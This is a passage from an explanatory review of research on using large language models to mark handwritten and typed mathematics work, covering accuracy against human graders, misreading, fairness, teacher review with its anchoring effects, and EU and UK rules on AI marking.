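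Under the generous instruction, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended were almost equally accurate per question, with errors of 1.87 and 1.88 points. Gemini's totals were closer to the human ones only because more of its errors cancelled out. A student whom Gemini marked too high on one question and too low on another could get the right total by luck, but the feedback on both questions would still be misleading.

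None of these totals would be safe to use. Judging from the reported figures, the human totals spanned about 30 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, giving every student the class average would have been off by about 6 points, a smaller error than that of any model in the table. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the smallest errors, but under the strict instruction its totals had a correlation of 0.01 with the human totals, so they were almost useless for telling which students had done better.

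The UCLouvain pipeline did far better on its entrance examination, with correlations above 0.9. Each of its requests contained one answer and one rubric. Sapkota and Murshed used ordinary chat interfaces and uploaded the students' answers as a data file. Gemini 3.5 Flash's first attempts on the full file were so poor that the researchers split the file into three. This difference in method may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differed, and there was only one set of human marks for comparison.

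### Marking a calculus course

The Irvine researchers tested their system on real quizzes in spring 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini transcribed each handwritten answer, then marked the transcription. Some algebra-heavy answers went to o3-mini, a reasoning model. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but few studies have compared an LLM's marks with teachers' marks on so much real coursework.

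Across 3,945 answers, the LLM's mark was on average 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistant's. On each quiz, between 68% and 86% of the LLM's marks were within one point of the teaching assistant's. Many of the questions were worth only three to six points, however, so a one-point difference is often substantial.

More than twenty reviewers, from advanced high-school students to graduate students, checked 3,851 of the LLM's evaluations. They judged about 80% fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. The reviewers saw the LLM's evaluations rather than marking blind, which may have made them more likely to agree.

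#### Two rubrics for one question

For most questions, the LLM marked each answer twice in separate requests, once with a fixed rubric that gave points for particular steps and once with a flexible rubric that gave credit for any sound reasoning. The system kept the higher mark.

In one question, students had to find the sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ from n = 3 to infinity. This is a geometric series with first term 4/729 and ratio 2/3, so the sum is (4/729) / (1 − 2/3) = 4/243. One student found the first term and ratio and wrote the correct formula, but used confusing notation and didn't simplify the fraction. The LLM gave the answer 2 points out of 3 under the fixed rubric, partly because the notation was unclear, and 3 under the flexible rubric, the same as the teaching assistant.

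The researchers tested this rule on the last two quizzes in each course, and its marks were closer to the assistants' than those from either rubric alone. But keeping the higher of two marks can only raise marks. If each rubric's mark is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the other, the higher mark is too high three times out of four, and half a point too generous on average. The rule worked at Irvine because the LLM was too strict, but it would make a lenient LLM's marks worse.

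#### Two kinds of unfair deduction

In one of two recurring kinds of unfair deduction, the LLM recognised that a solution was valid but took off points because it was untidy or unconventional. The researchers added an instruction not to penalise style.

The other came from the answer sheet, which had a separate box for the final answer. In the solution area, the surrounding working helped the LLM read unclear symbols. The box held only a few characters, so the LLM was more likely to misread a correct answer there and mark it wrong. A hybrid system can largely avoid this by having students type the final answer, as in Part A of the invented task, and checking it with a rule.

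Abandoned attempts caused similar trouble. A student integrating s ln s first chose the wrong parts, then started again and got the right answer. The LLM gave 2 points out of 3 because of the false start. After the researchers told it not to penalise mistakes that a student later corrects, it gave all 3.

### Did the LLM misread the page or misapply the rubric?

Levine and colleagues separated these two kinds of error. They tested three models from the second half of 2025 on photographs of handwritten work from two university courses. The 440 numerical methods students worked in groups of three for extra credit, while the 245 dynamics students sat supervised midterm examinations. Instructors marked every submission against a rubric, and the researchers compared the LLMs' judgements on each criterion with the instructors'.

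| Question | Submissions | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Share of Gemini's errors due to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical methods 1 | 55 | 95% | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Numerical methods 2 | 69 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Numerical methods 3 | 122 | 97% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Dynamics 1 | 242 | 89% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Dynamics 2 | 112 | 92% | 88% | 93% | 75% |

The researchers attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading. This appears to be a simple average over the five questions, so a question with about five errors counts as much as one with more than a hundred. Pooling all the errors gives a figure closer to three-quarters. That figure is also an estimate, because the researchers sorted the errors by reading the LLM's output, which may not show what caused a verdict.

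Misreading is still the main problem, and poor photographs caused much of it. Some were blurred or rotated, even though students could preview and crop them. Instructors could often work out what a student had written on a partly legible page, but the LLMs omitted or misread parts of it. Sometimes they invented text that resembled the model solution in their instructions. In one case, Gemini reported a correct final answer that did not appear in the rotated photograph it was grading. Such inventions help explain why Gemini gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld deserved credit.

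Errors in applying the rubric were more varied. On one question, the rubric accepted either a vector or its negative, because the question did not fix the sign. GPT-5.1 occasionally failed to recognise the negative, which helps explain why its accuracy on that question was only 87%. In other cases, models gave credit to answers that had only some of the required elements, or rejected a rounded decimal because they had miscalculated the exact fraction. Computer algebra could check the sign and the decimal exactly if the LLM passed it the student's expression.

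At Irvine, the reviewers judged 12% of the transcriptions too poor to use. On one difficult set of 171 solutions, most failures involved fractions within fractions, where the LLM misjudged how far the main fraction bar extended. It also had trouble with crossed-out work, and when instructed to ignore it, the LLM often left out valid symbols nearby.

#### Arithmetic and drawings

For simple arithmetic, an LLM can misread a pupil's answer and still give the right verdict. If the correct answer is 24 and the pupil wrote 27, a model that reads 21 will still mark it wrong. In Henkel and colleagues' study of Ghanaian pupils, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from early 2025, read 89% of the final answers correctly but gave the right verdict on 95%. The other three models, from 2024 and early 2025, gave the right verdict on 77% to 84% of answers.

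Drawings were much harder to mark. Kappa with the agreed human marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 when the four models were given only the image. When people added a neutral description of what the pupil had drawn, it rose to between 0.43 and 0.47, about the same as the kappa of 0.45 between two teachers. The models' main difficulty was therefore recognising what was in the drawing. Newer models may do this better, but teachers would still often disagree about the marks.

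### Too harsh or too generous?

LLM markers show no consistent tendency to be harsh or generous. The Irvine system was too strict, while Gemini 3 Flash was too lenient. At UCLouvain, the same model was stricter than the human markers in Geometry and more generous in Analysis. Levine and colleagues expected some models or questions to lean consistently one way but found no such pattern.

A human grader and an LLM can also give different marks because their rubrics differ, without either making a mistake. One Irvine question asked students to find the local maximum of x/(x² + 9). One student made an error in the derivative but found the right point, x = 3, without justifying it or calculating the value there. The teaching assistant gave 2 points, using a rubric with only a few possible marks. The LLM gave 5 because its rubric had separate points for each part of the solution. The researchers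 considered both marks defensible.

A school can measure the average shift by having teachers mark a sample of the same work. It should be cautious about correcting the shift by adding a constant to every mark. Adding 0.40 points to each answer at Irvine would have made the averages match, but it would also have raised marks that were already right. Most of the error there was not a uniform shift. Finding the cause, such as an instruction that is too strict or a box that the LLM misreads, helps the students who lost points.

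### Does the LLM give the same mark twice?

The Irvine researchers had both models mark the 171 difficult solutions three times, using the same transcriptions each time. GPT-4.1 mini gave identical marks in all three runs on 77% of the solutions, and o3-mini on 73%. When o3-mini's marks changed, they tended to change by more. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.32 points, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4.1 mini.

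Repeatability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the models, because o3-mini was less repeatable than GPT-4.1 mini but the better marker. Two reviewers compared the models' marks with their own and usually called it a tie. One found o3-mini closer on 29% of the solutions and GPT-4.1 mini closer on 8%, while the other's figures were 18% and 15%. Both also preferred o3-mini's feedback.

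#### Taking the majority of ten runs

Bhandari and Pardos, in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (2025), tested whether repeated marking makes the result more accurate. Three OpenAI models judged 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions as right or wrong. Each model had the correct answer and marked every solution once, then ten more times to get a majority verdict. LLMs wrote the solutions, so the work was tidier than students' work usually is.

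| Model | One run | Majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.64% | 91.93% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 94.42% | 94.47% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) | 92.26% | 93.07% |

Taking a majority vote over ten runs, which requires ten times as many requests, improved accuracy by between 0.05 and 1.3 percentage points. The gain was small because voting removes only errors that vary from run to run. If a model marks a particular answer wrongly 20% of the time, independently in each run, the chance that six or more of the ten runs are wrong is 0.6%. If it marks the answer wrongly 80% of the time, that chance is 97%.

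On the sixth question, human markers accepted 17% of the solutions, but GPT-4o accepted 44% in a single run and 45% by majority vote. Its accuracy was 67% either way. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three models, was 93% accurate on the same question. On another question, however, GPT-4.1 nano reached only 76%, while GPT-4o reached 87%, so neither model was more accurate on both questions.

The repeated runs at UCLouvain and on AMMORE likewise agreed with each other more closely than with the human marks. Repeated marking is therefore more useful for flagging problems than for confirming marks, since runs that agree may still be wrong. If three runs give three different marks, the answer or the rubric is probably ambiguous.

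### Are better problem-solvers better markers?

A teacher who cannot solve a problem will usually struggle to mark it, and the same might be true of an LLM. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested this in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* They gave GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) 800 problems from two sets, school word problems and the harder MATH set. Each model tried to solve the problems and, separately, looked for the first wrong step in someone else's solution, or said that there was none.

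| Model and problem set | Judged correctly when the model had solved the problem | Judged correctly when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, word problems | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, word problems | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

Both models correctly passed 73% to 97% of solutions without errors, but located the error in only 5% to 10% of solutions that had one. Easy problems are more likely to come with correct solutions, and models are also more likely to solve them. That alone could produce much of the strong link between solving a problem and marking it correctly, even if solving a problem did not help a model mark it.

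The very low scores on faulty solutions are also doubtful. In one example, GPT-4 found the same mistake as the human annotator, a wrong claim about the signs of sine and cosine, but called it step 3 instead of step 2. The benchmark counts steps from zero, so a model that counted from one would have failed on many solutions it understood.

Other comparisons between models gave mixed results. In the Singapore study of primary mathematics, the reasoning model o3 was a much better marker than GPT-4o, and at Irvine o3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4.1 mini. In Levine and colleagues' study, however, the smaller GPT-5 mini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 on all five questions.

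Checking a solution can also be easier than finding one. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem in which a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, and the task is to find 1/a + 1/b. GPT-4 could not solve it, but it correctly accepted a solution that used the sum of cubes to get ab = 43/3 and an answer of 21/43. A model's ability to solve the problem probably matters most when a student uses a method that the reference solution does not cover. On routine school exercises, a newer model is more likely to mark incorrectly because it misreads handwriting or the rubric is vague than because it cannot do the mathematics.

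### Are the marks equally good for all students?

A system can agree well with teachers on average and still treat some students unfairly. There is much less evidence on fairness than on overall accuracy, even for essays, where a student's writing style is more likely to affect an LLM's marks. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether an LLM's accuracy depends on the writer's first language.

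#### Language

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal English (one version ended with "boom x = 4"), and in the style of a non-native speaker. Two open models from late 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style.

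The instructions did not work for essays. Informal language lowered scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Only one of the twelve tests in mathematics and programming gave a statistically significant result, a penalty of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen, so it could be a coincidence.

This is only partly reassuring, because nearly all the mathematics answers got close to full marks. The test therefore shows little about partly correct work, where a marker has more room for judgement. Jadhav and colleagues also used only 20 mathematics questions and wrote the answers themselves.

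Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, took 394 real answers from ASSISTments that contained features of African American Vernacular English, such as "They be similar" for "They are similar". They changed that one feature to standard English in a copy of each answer and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score both versions. The dialect feature did not affect the scores, but the wording of the instructions did. Most of the copies still contained other non-standard English, so the experiment tested a small change in wording rather than the difference between two students' ways of writing.

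A student's language probably matters more for some criteria than for others. If the invented student had written "multiply is zero so one must be zero" in Part B, a teacher would probably have given the point for B3. An LLM would have to find the reason despite the grammar. The factorisation that earns B1 is the same in any dialect. Even a small gap can matter on a practice platform, because wrong rejections can lead to the student getting easier questions, as in the simulation by Kamalov and colleagues.

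A school can test whether the marks depend on a student's English by taking a few answers to its own questions, including partly correct ones, rewriting them in the English its language learners use, and comparing the marks on each criterion. Text in a student's answer can also influence an LLM marker in ways unrelated to the mathematics.

#### Handwriting

An LLM's random errors may cancel out over a long examination, but students with cramped handwriting or a poor camera are likely to lose marks on many questions because the model misreads their work. Neither Levine and colleagues nor the Irvine researchers report whether misreadings were concentrated among particular students.

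In a survey of 301 calculus students at Irvine, about 60% found the LLM's feedback very or mostly accurate. Misread handwriting was among the most frequent complaints in their written comments. Levine and colleagues suggest showing students the transcription before they submit, which would let them correct it. In an exam, the system would have to prevent them from correcting their mathematics at the same time.

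#### Unusual methods

Language-model marking can also favour students who write what the rubric's author expected. The Irvine reviewers found that the LLM took off too many points for valid methods that the rubric did not list, and was too lenient with explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning.

The wording of the rubric can reduce this problem. Suppose a student solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by completing the square, which gives (x − 5/2)² = 1/4 and so x = 2 or x = 3. If B1 required "a correct factorisation", an LLM reading it literally would withhold 2 of the 4 points for Part B. The actual criterion requires "a form that gives the roots" and gives factorisation only as an example, so the student should get both points.

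## What does teacher review catch, and what does it cost?

A better rubric prevents some wrong marks, but the LLM will still propose others, and a teacher can correct only the ones they look at. A school can have teachers check every mark, only the marks the system flags as doubtful, or a random sample. It can also release all the marks and wait for students to appeal.

### Which errors does each kind of review leave?

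Suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 marks and 50 of them are wrong, 25 too high and 25 too low. The system flags 100 marks as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. Students successfully appeal against 15 of the marks that are too low. The last column of the table assumes the reviewer misses one wrong mark in five.

| Form of review | Marks reviewed | Wrong marks left if the reviewer corrects all they see | Wrong marks left if the reviewer corrects 80% |
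|---|---|---|---|
| Every mark | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Flagged marks only | 100 | 20 | 26 |
| Random sample | 100 | about 45 | about 46 |
| Appeals only | at least 15 | 35 | 38 |

Flagging makes good use of a teacher's time because 30% of the flagged marks are wrong, compared with 5% of all marks. The system was confident about the 20 wrong marks it didn't flag, so nobody has a reason to check them.

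Reviewing a random sample corrects very few marks, but it lets the school estimate how many wrong marks it is about to release. If a teacher finds 5 wrong marks in a sample of 100, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. A school that already reviews flagged marks could sample the other 900 to estimate how many wrong marks the flags miss. If only 20 of those 900 were wrong, though, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 9% of the time.

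Appeals correct none of the 25 marks that are too high, since students seldom complain about undeserved points. Appeals also depend on students noticing an error and being willing to challenge it.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university examinations, found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals, with the AI 0.68 marks higher on average. The remaining differences most affected students near grade boundaries. A school could therefore have teachers review every total close to a boundary, however confident the system is. The Analysis results at UCLouvain suggest that the margin should be wider than 1.5 points.

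### Checking every mark in Brussels

Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, describe a system in which a person checks every mark. They used it for six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises, in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Together, the tests could add at most one point to an examination grade out of 20.

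1. Software cuts each answer out of the scanned sheet and removes anything that identifies the student.
2. GPT-5.1 marks the answer five times in separate requests, using a worked solution and a detailed grading key.
3. The software takes the highest of the five scores as the provisional mark and flags answers on which the scores differ widely.
4. A grader sees the answer, the five scores, any flag and the LLM's reasons, then accepts or changes the provisional mark.

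The researchers chose the highest score to protect students from marks that were too low. This pushes marks upwards, as with the two rubrics at Irvine. When the highest score fell outside the range of the two human marks, it was usually above that range.

#### How much time did it save?

Six experienced graders each marked two questions both by hand and with the LLM's provisional marks. For each question, one grader started by hand and another started with the LLM. Marking with the LLM took 23.3% less time on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be almost nothing. Across the twelve individual comparisons, the change in time ranged from 42% less to 32% more. The paper's introduction gives a lower average saving of about 16%.

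These timings don't include preparing the grading keys, which the researchers had to revise repeatedly. One early key, for a question about a limit, gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly". The LLM awarded them for any factorisation in the answer, even one that did not help find the limit.

If marking an answer by hand takes a minute, a 23.3% saving is about 14 seconds per answer. It would take about 515 answers to recover two extra hours spent on a key. A lecturer with 100 students would need to reuse the question for several years to reach that number, while a course with 1,000 students would reach it in one test.

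#### Did the LLM and the graders agree?

The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for each question. The LLM's mark here is the median of its five scores.

| Test and question | Two graders, by hand | Grader 1 and LLM | Grader 2 and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, question 2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Test 3, question 2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, question 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, question 2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
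| Test 5, question 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, question 2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On three of the six questions, each grader agreed with the LLM more closely than two graders working by hand agreed with each other. The low value of 0.50 arose because the graders applied a step missing from the grading key.

The last two columns are weak evidence of accuracy, because graders could see the LLM's provisional mark and reasons when they decided on their own mark. A grader who approved every mark without reading the answer would have agreed with the LLM almost perfectly. The marks that graders gave by hand are a better test, and these typically differed from the LLM's by one point out of 10, the same as the typical difference between two graders.

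When graders used the LLM, the typical gap between their marks and its marks shrank, but the average gap stayed about the same. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues say this is consistent with **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The average stayed up because about 3% of the marks differed from the LLM's by more than any two human graders' marks differed from each other. Review evidently caught some serious errors, but the study does not report how many of the LLM's wrong marks the graders accepted.

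### Are graders drawn towards the first mark they see?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The suggestion was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell each teacher that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

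The task was easy because the teachers had a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Yet in the harsh case, where the suggested mark of 5 was 3 points too low, they removed only about half of the error. On average, their marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, and about 1.6 when it supposedly came from an AI.

The researchers' main result is that the gap was 22% larger with the AI label. That figure comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the two averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The regression presumably adjusts for differences between teachers. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

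Teachers who thought the AI more capable were more likely to leave its harsh mark unchanged. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and this group is also the most likely to adopt AI marking early.

This short survey covered one exercise and did not affect any real student's grade, so teachers may be more careful with their own classes. All the teachers saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how they would have marked without one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment that includes this comparison, in which school teachers grade short samples of work with no AI mark, with an AI mark, or with an AI mark and a one-sentence reason.

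The reason could make anchoring worse, since teachers in Uma and colleagues' study missed more of the wrong marks when they saw full explanations.

### Checking only the marks on which the LLM disagrees with itself

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested a method called SURE at the University of Amsterdam on 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises. The answers came from a programming course, so the results may not carry over to mathematics. Each answer could score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

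An LLM marks each answer 20 times. SURE takes the most common score as the proposed mark and the share of runs that gave it as the certainty. If 13 runs give 0.75 and seven give 0.5, the proposed mark is 0.75 and the certainty is 13/20 = 0.65. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.7, so a person would re-mark the answer.

In one study, researchers chose the threshold on one assignment and tested it on four others. They report that selective review cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%. When they combined three small LLMs, 70% to 90% of students' grades fell within the range that the human graders would have given.

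The teacher review was simulated. Four researchers had already marked the answers independently, and the simulation replaced each flagged mark with one of theirs. The LLM's proposals therefore could not have influenced their marks, and the estimated review time was the time they had spent on those answers while marking the full set. A teacher who sees the LLM's proposed mark might correct fewer errors, and one who switches between questions might take longer over each answer.

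#### Errors that the runs agree on

SURE can miss a consistent error, just as a majority vote can. If the LLM gives the same wrong score to an answer in 80% of its runs, the certainty is about 0.8, and SURE will usually release the wrong mark. If it gives that score in only 60% of runs, SURE will usually flag the answer.

In Brussels, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors. Their system used five runs instead of 20 and a finer scale of marks, so some variation was probably harmless. The Amsterdam result may also look stronger than it is, because a flag can be useful on average without cleanly separating the two.

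#### Where should the threshold be?

Korthals and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of wrong marks that the system flags, FP is the number of correct marks it flags, and FN is the number of wrong marks it misses. In the example with 1,000 marks, these are 30, 70 and 20, so F1 is 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.4.

The formula gives a missed error and an unnecessary check the same weight. That may suit homework, but in an entrance examination a wrong mark matters far more than a minute of a teacher's time, so the school should set a higher threshold and accept more unnecessary checks.

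#### Correcting the rubric as well as the mark

Review is more valuable when teachers look for patterns in the errors. In the Amsterdam course, one rubric took off a point if the student did not explicitly mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote some version of "you cannot divide by 0". The researchers changed the rubric to accept any answer that somehow explained or mentioned this, and the share of wrong scores on the question fell from 45% to 14%.

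Korthals and colleagues also tested the larger GPT-5 and suggest that models like it might make human review unnecessary. That may be true of typed answers with a clear rubric, but their test did not include photographs of handwriting.

### Pensieve's review screen

Pensieve is a commercial platform for marking handwritten and typed work in science and mathematics. Its developers evaluate it in *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and report that it has graded more than 300,000 answers at over 20 institutions.

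The left side of the review screen shows the student's work and a transcription. The right side shows the proposed grade, the chosen rubric items, comments, a short summary of the reasons and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Instructors can rely on the AI for homework and review every grade below high confidence in an examination. They can also require manual confirmation of AI grades, or hide the AI's grade, which would let them mark an answer without being influenced by it.

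Before the main grading, instructors correct a few examples, and the system turns their corrections into written instructions for applying the rubric. These instructions resemble the rules GradeOpt adds, but instructors can see and edit them while marking the class.

The AI's high-confidence grades matched the instructors' 95.4% of the time overall and 93.5% of the time in mathematics. The paper does not report whether the instructors saw the AI's grades before assigning their own, so anchoring may have raised these figures.

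Yang and colleagues estimate an average time saving of 65%, but they calculated it with a formula instead of timing people:

time with Pensieve = t × (N − c)

where t is the usual time per answer, N is the number of answers and c is the number of correct high-confidence grades. Suppose 700 of 1,000 grades are high-confidence and 95.4% of those are correct. Then c is about 668, and the formula gives a saving of 67%.

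An instructor who skips all 700 high-confidence grades saves 70% of the time but releases the 32 that are wrong. One who opens all 700 can correct them but saves much less. To correct them and still save about 70%, the instructor would have to know which 32 were wrong without opening the other 668. The Brussels timings are a better guide to how long it takes to check every mark, because they come from people doing the work.

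### When suggestions help teaching assistants

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied suggested grades and suggested comments separately. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM system using o3-mini each independently graded the same 30 submissions to a hard proof question from an undergraduate course on economics and computing. The question had five parts, each building on the last.

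The table shows how often two graders chose the same rubric item.

| Pair of graders | Solution quality, all parts | Solution quality, last part | Writing quality, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 86.7% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Graduate assistant and LLM | 67.3% | 33.3% | 82.0% |
| Undergraduate assistant and LLM | 62.7% | 33.3% | 78.7% |

The LLM often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took off credit for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. When assistants disagreed with each other, it was often because one had missed an error. An LLM could therefore help by pointing out possible errors and leaving the assistant to decide how serious they are.

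The researchers asked 13 other assistants to rank comments without knowing who had written them. The assistants could also choose to write their own. When both human graders had commented on an answer, the LLM's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option, but last in 23.

The assistants liked it as a starting point for work with major errors because it thoroughly explained what was wrong and how to improve the work. They found it too long for mostly correct proofs, and some disagreed with its requests for more explanation. When neither human grader had written any feedback, assistants preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 rankings.

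In the invented task, the LLM could draft a comment on the missing reason in Part B, and the teacher could shorten or delete the comment. For a student with full marks, the system could leave the comment blank by default.

These results do not show whether suggestions make assistants faster or more accurate, because no assistant saw the LLM's marks while grading.

### Is approving a mark the same as judging it?

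*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a comment piece by Jim Dickinson on the British higher-education site Wonkhe, argues that a teacher's signature does not make an AI's mark the teacher's judgement. He says a mark on the screen becomes the default, and disagreeing with it takes effort. He argues that a first pass by AI saves time only if the academic does not really redo the thinking, in which case the judgement is no longer theirs.

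As Dickinson points out, Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, warns that people may be worse at checking marks than at giving them. Williamson also accepts that a proper human review of every response would not make marking more efficient. Having a person and an AI mark in parallel would avoid anchoring, but the person would do as much work as before.

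Dickinson's argument is right about hurried approval, but it goes too far if it implies that all the time saved comes from skipped thinking. Checking a specific claim can take less time than finding the problem. If the LLM reports that no reason follows the factorisation in Part B, the teacher can read the student's few lines and decide whether that is true and whether it matters, without searching the whole solution. This works best for missing steps and wrong calculations. It works less well when the LLM has overlooked an error, because then no claim draws the teacher's attention to it.

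The Brussels timings do not separate the time saved by this kind of help from any time saved because graders looked less carefully. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment says people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

A school could estimate how many wrong marks a teacher catches by adding deliberately wrong marks to the review queue. If it plants 20 and the teacher corrects 12, the catch rate is about 60%. At that rate, checking all 1,000 marks in the example would leave about 20 errors instead of none. Before releasing results, the school would have to remove any planted marks the teacher missed. It could also hide the LLM's marks for a random tenth of the answers and compare the teacher's marks with and without suggestions.

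A review that fails these tests still takes time, and it may lead students and staff to trust the marks more than they should. In that case, the school could have teachers mark fewer answers independently, including those of every student whose total is near a grade boundary. Teachers could also mark first and have the LLM check for mistakes, such as the misclicks at UCLouvain. This saves no marking time, but it prevents the LLM from influencing the teacher's first judgement.

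### What the rules require

#### The European Union

Korthals and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats AI grading as "high-risk" and requires human oversight. The category covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. It could therefore apply to an LLM that chooses a student's next lesson on a practice platform, as well as to one that marks exams.

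Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. If a student fails an entrance examination, a record of each criterion and any change a person made would help the university provide that explanation.

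The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Schools and universities should confirm the date in force before planning around either.

#### School qualifications in England

Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels, and told all awarding organisations, including the examination boards, so in September 2023. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it was also concerned that bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. A notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, adds that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. The notice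 also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026. In *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's statement that its approach "remains the same".

Williamson writes that using AI as the sole or *primary* marker would break the current rules, so a teacher's approval of an LLM's first mark may not be enough. She also describes the amount of human involvement needed for accountability as unresolved. Ofqual is more supportive of using AI to check human marking.

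Ofqual's 2024 paper does not count computer marking as AI if experts set the marking scheme and the system cannot adapt beyond it. If the invented task were part of a GCSE, a rule could probably still mark Part A. A trained examiner would have to mark Parts B and C, and an LLM could check those marks for errors.

#### Universities in the United Kingdom

Ofqual's rule does not cover university degrees. Students in England and Wales can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which by law cannot consider matters of academic judgement. According to Wonkhe's article, this exemption applies only if an expert has formed a view of the work. The adjudicator can still examine the facts, including who or what decided the mark.

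In one of the adjudicator's published cases, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI-detection tool. A university that uses an LLM for first marks could not rely on the same defence and would need to show what the marker looked at and decided. A log containing only "approved" would be poor evidence of that.
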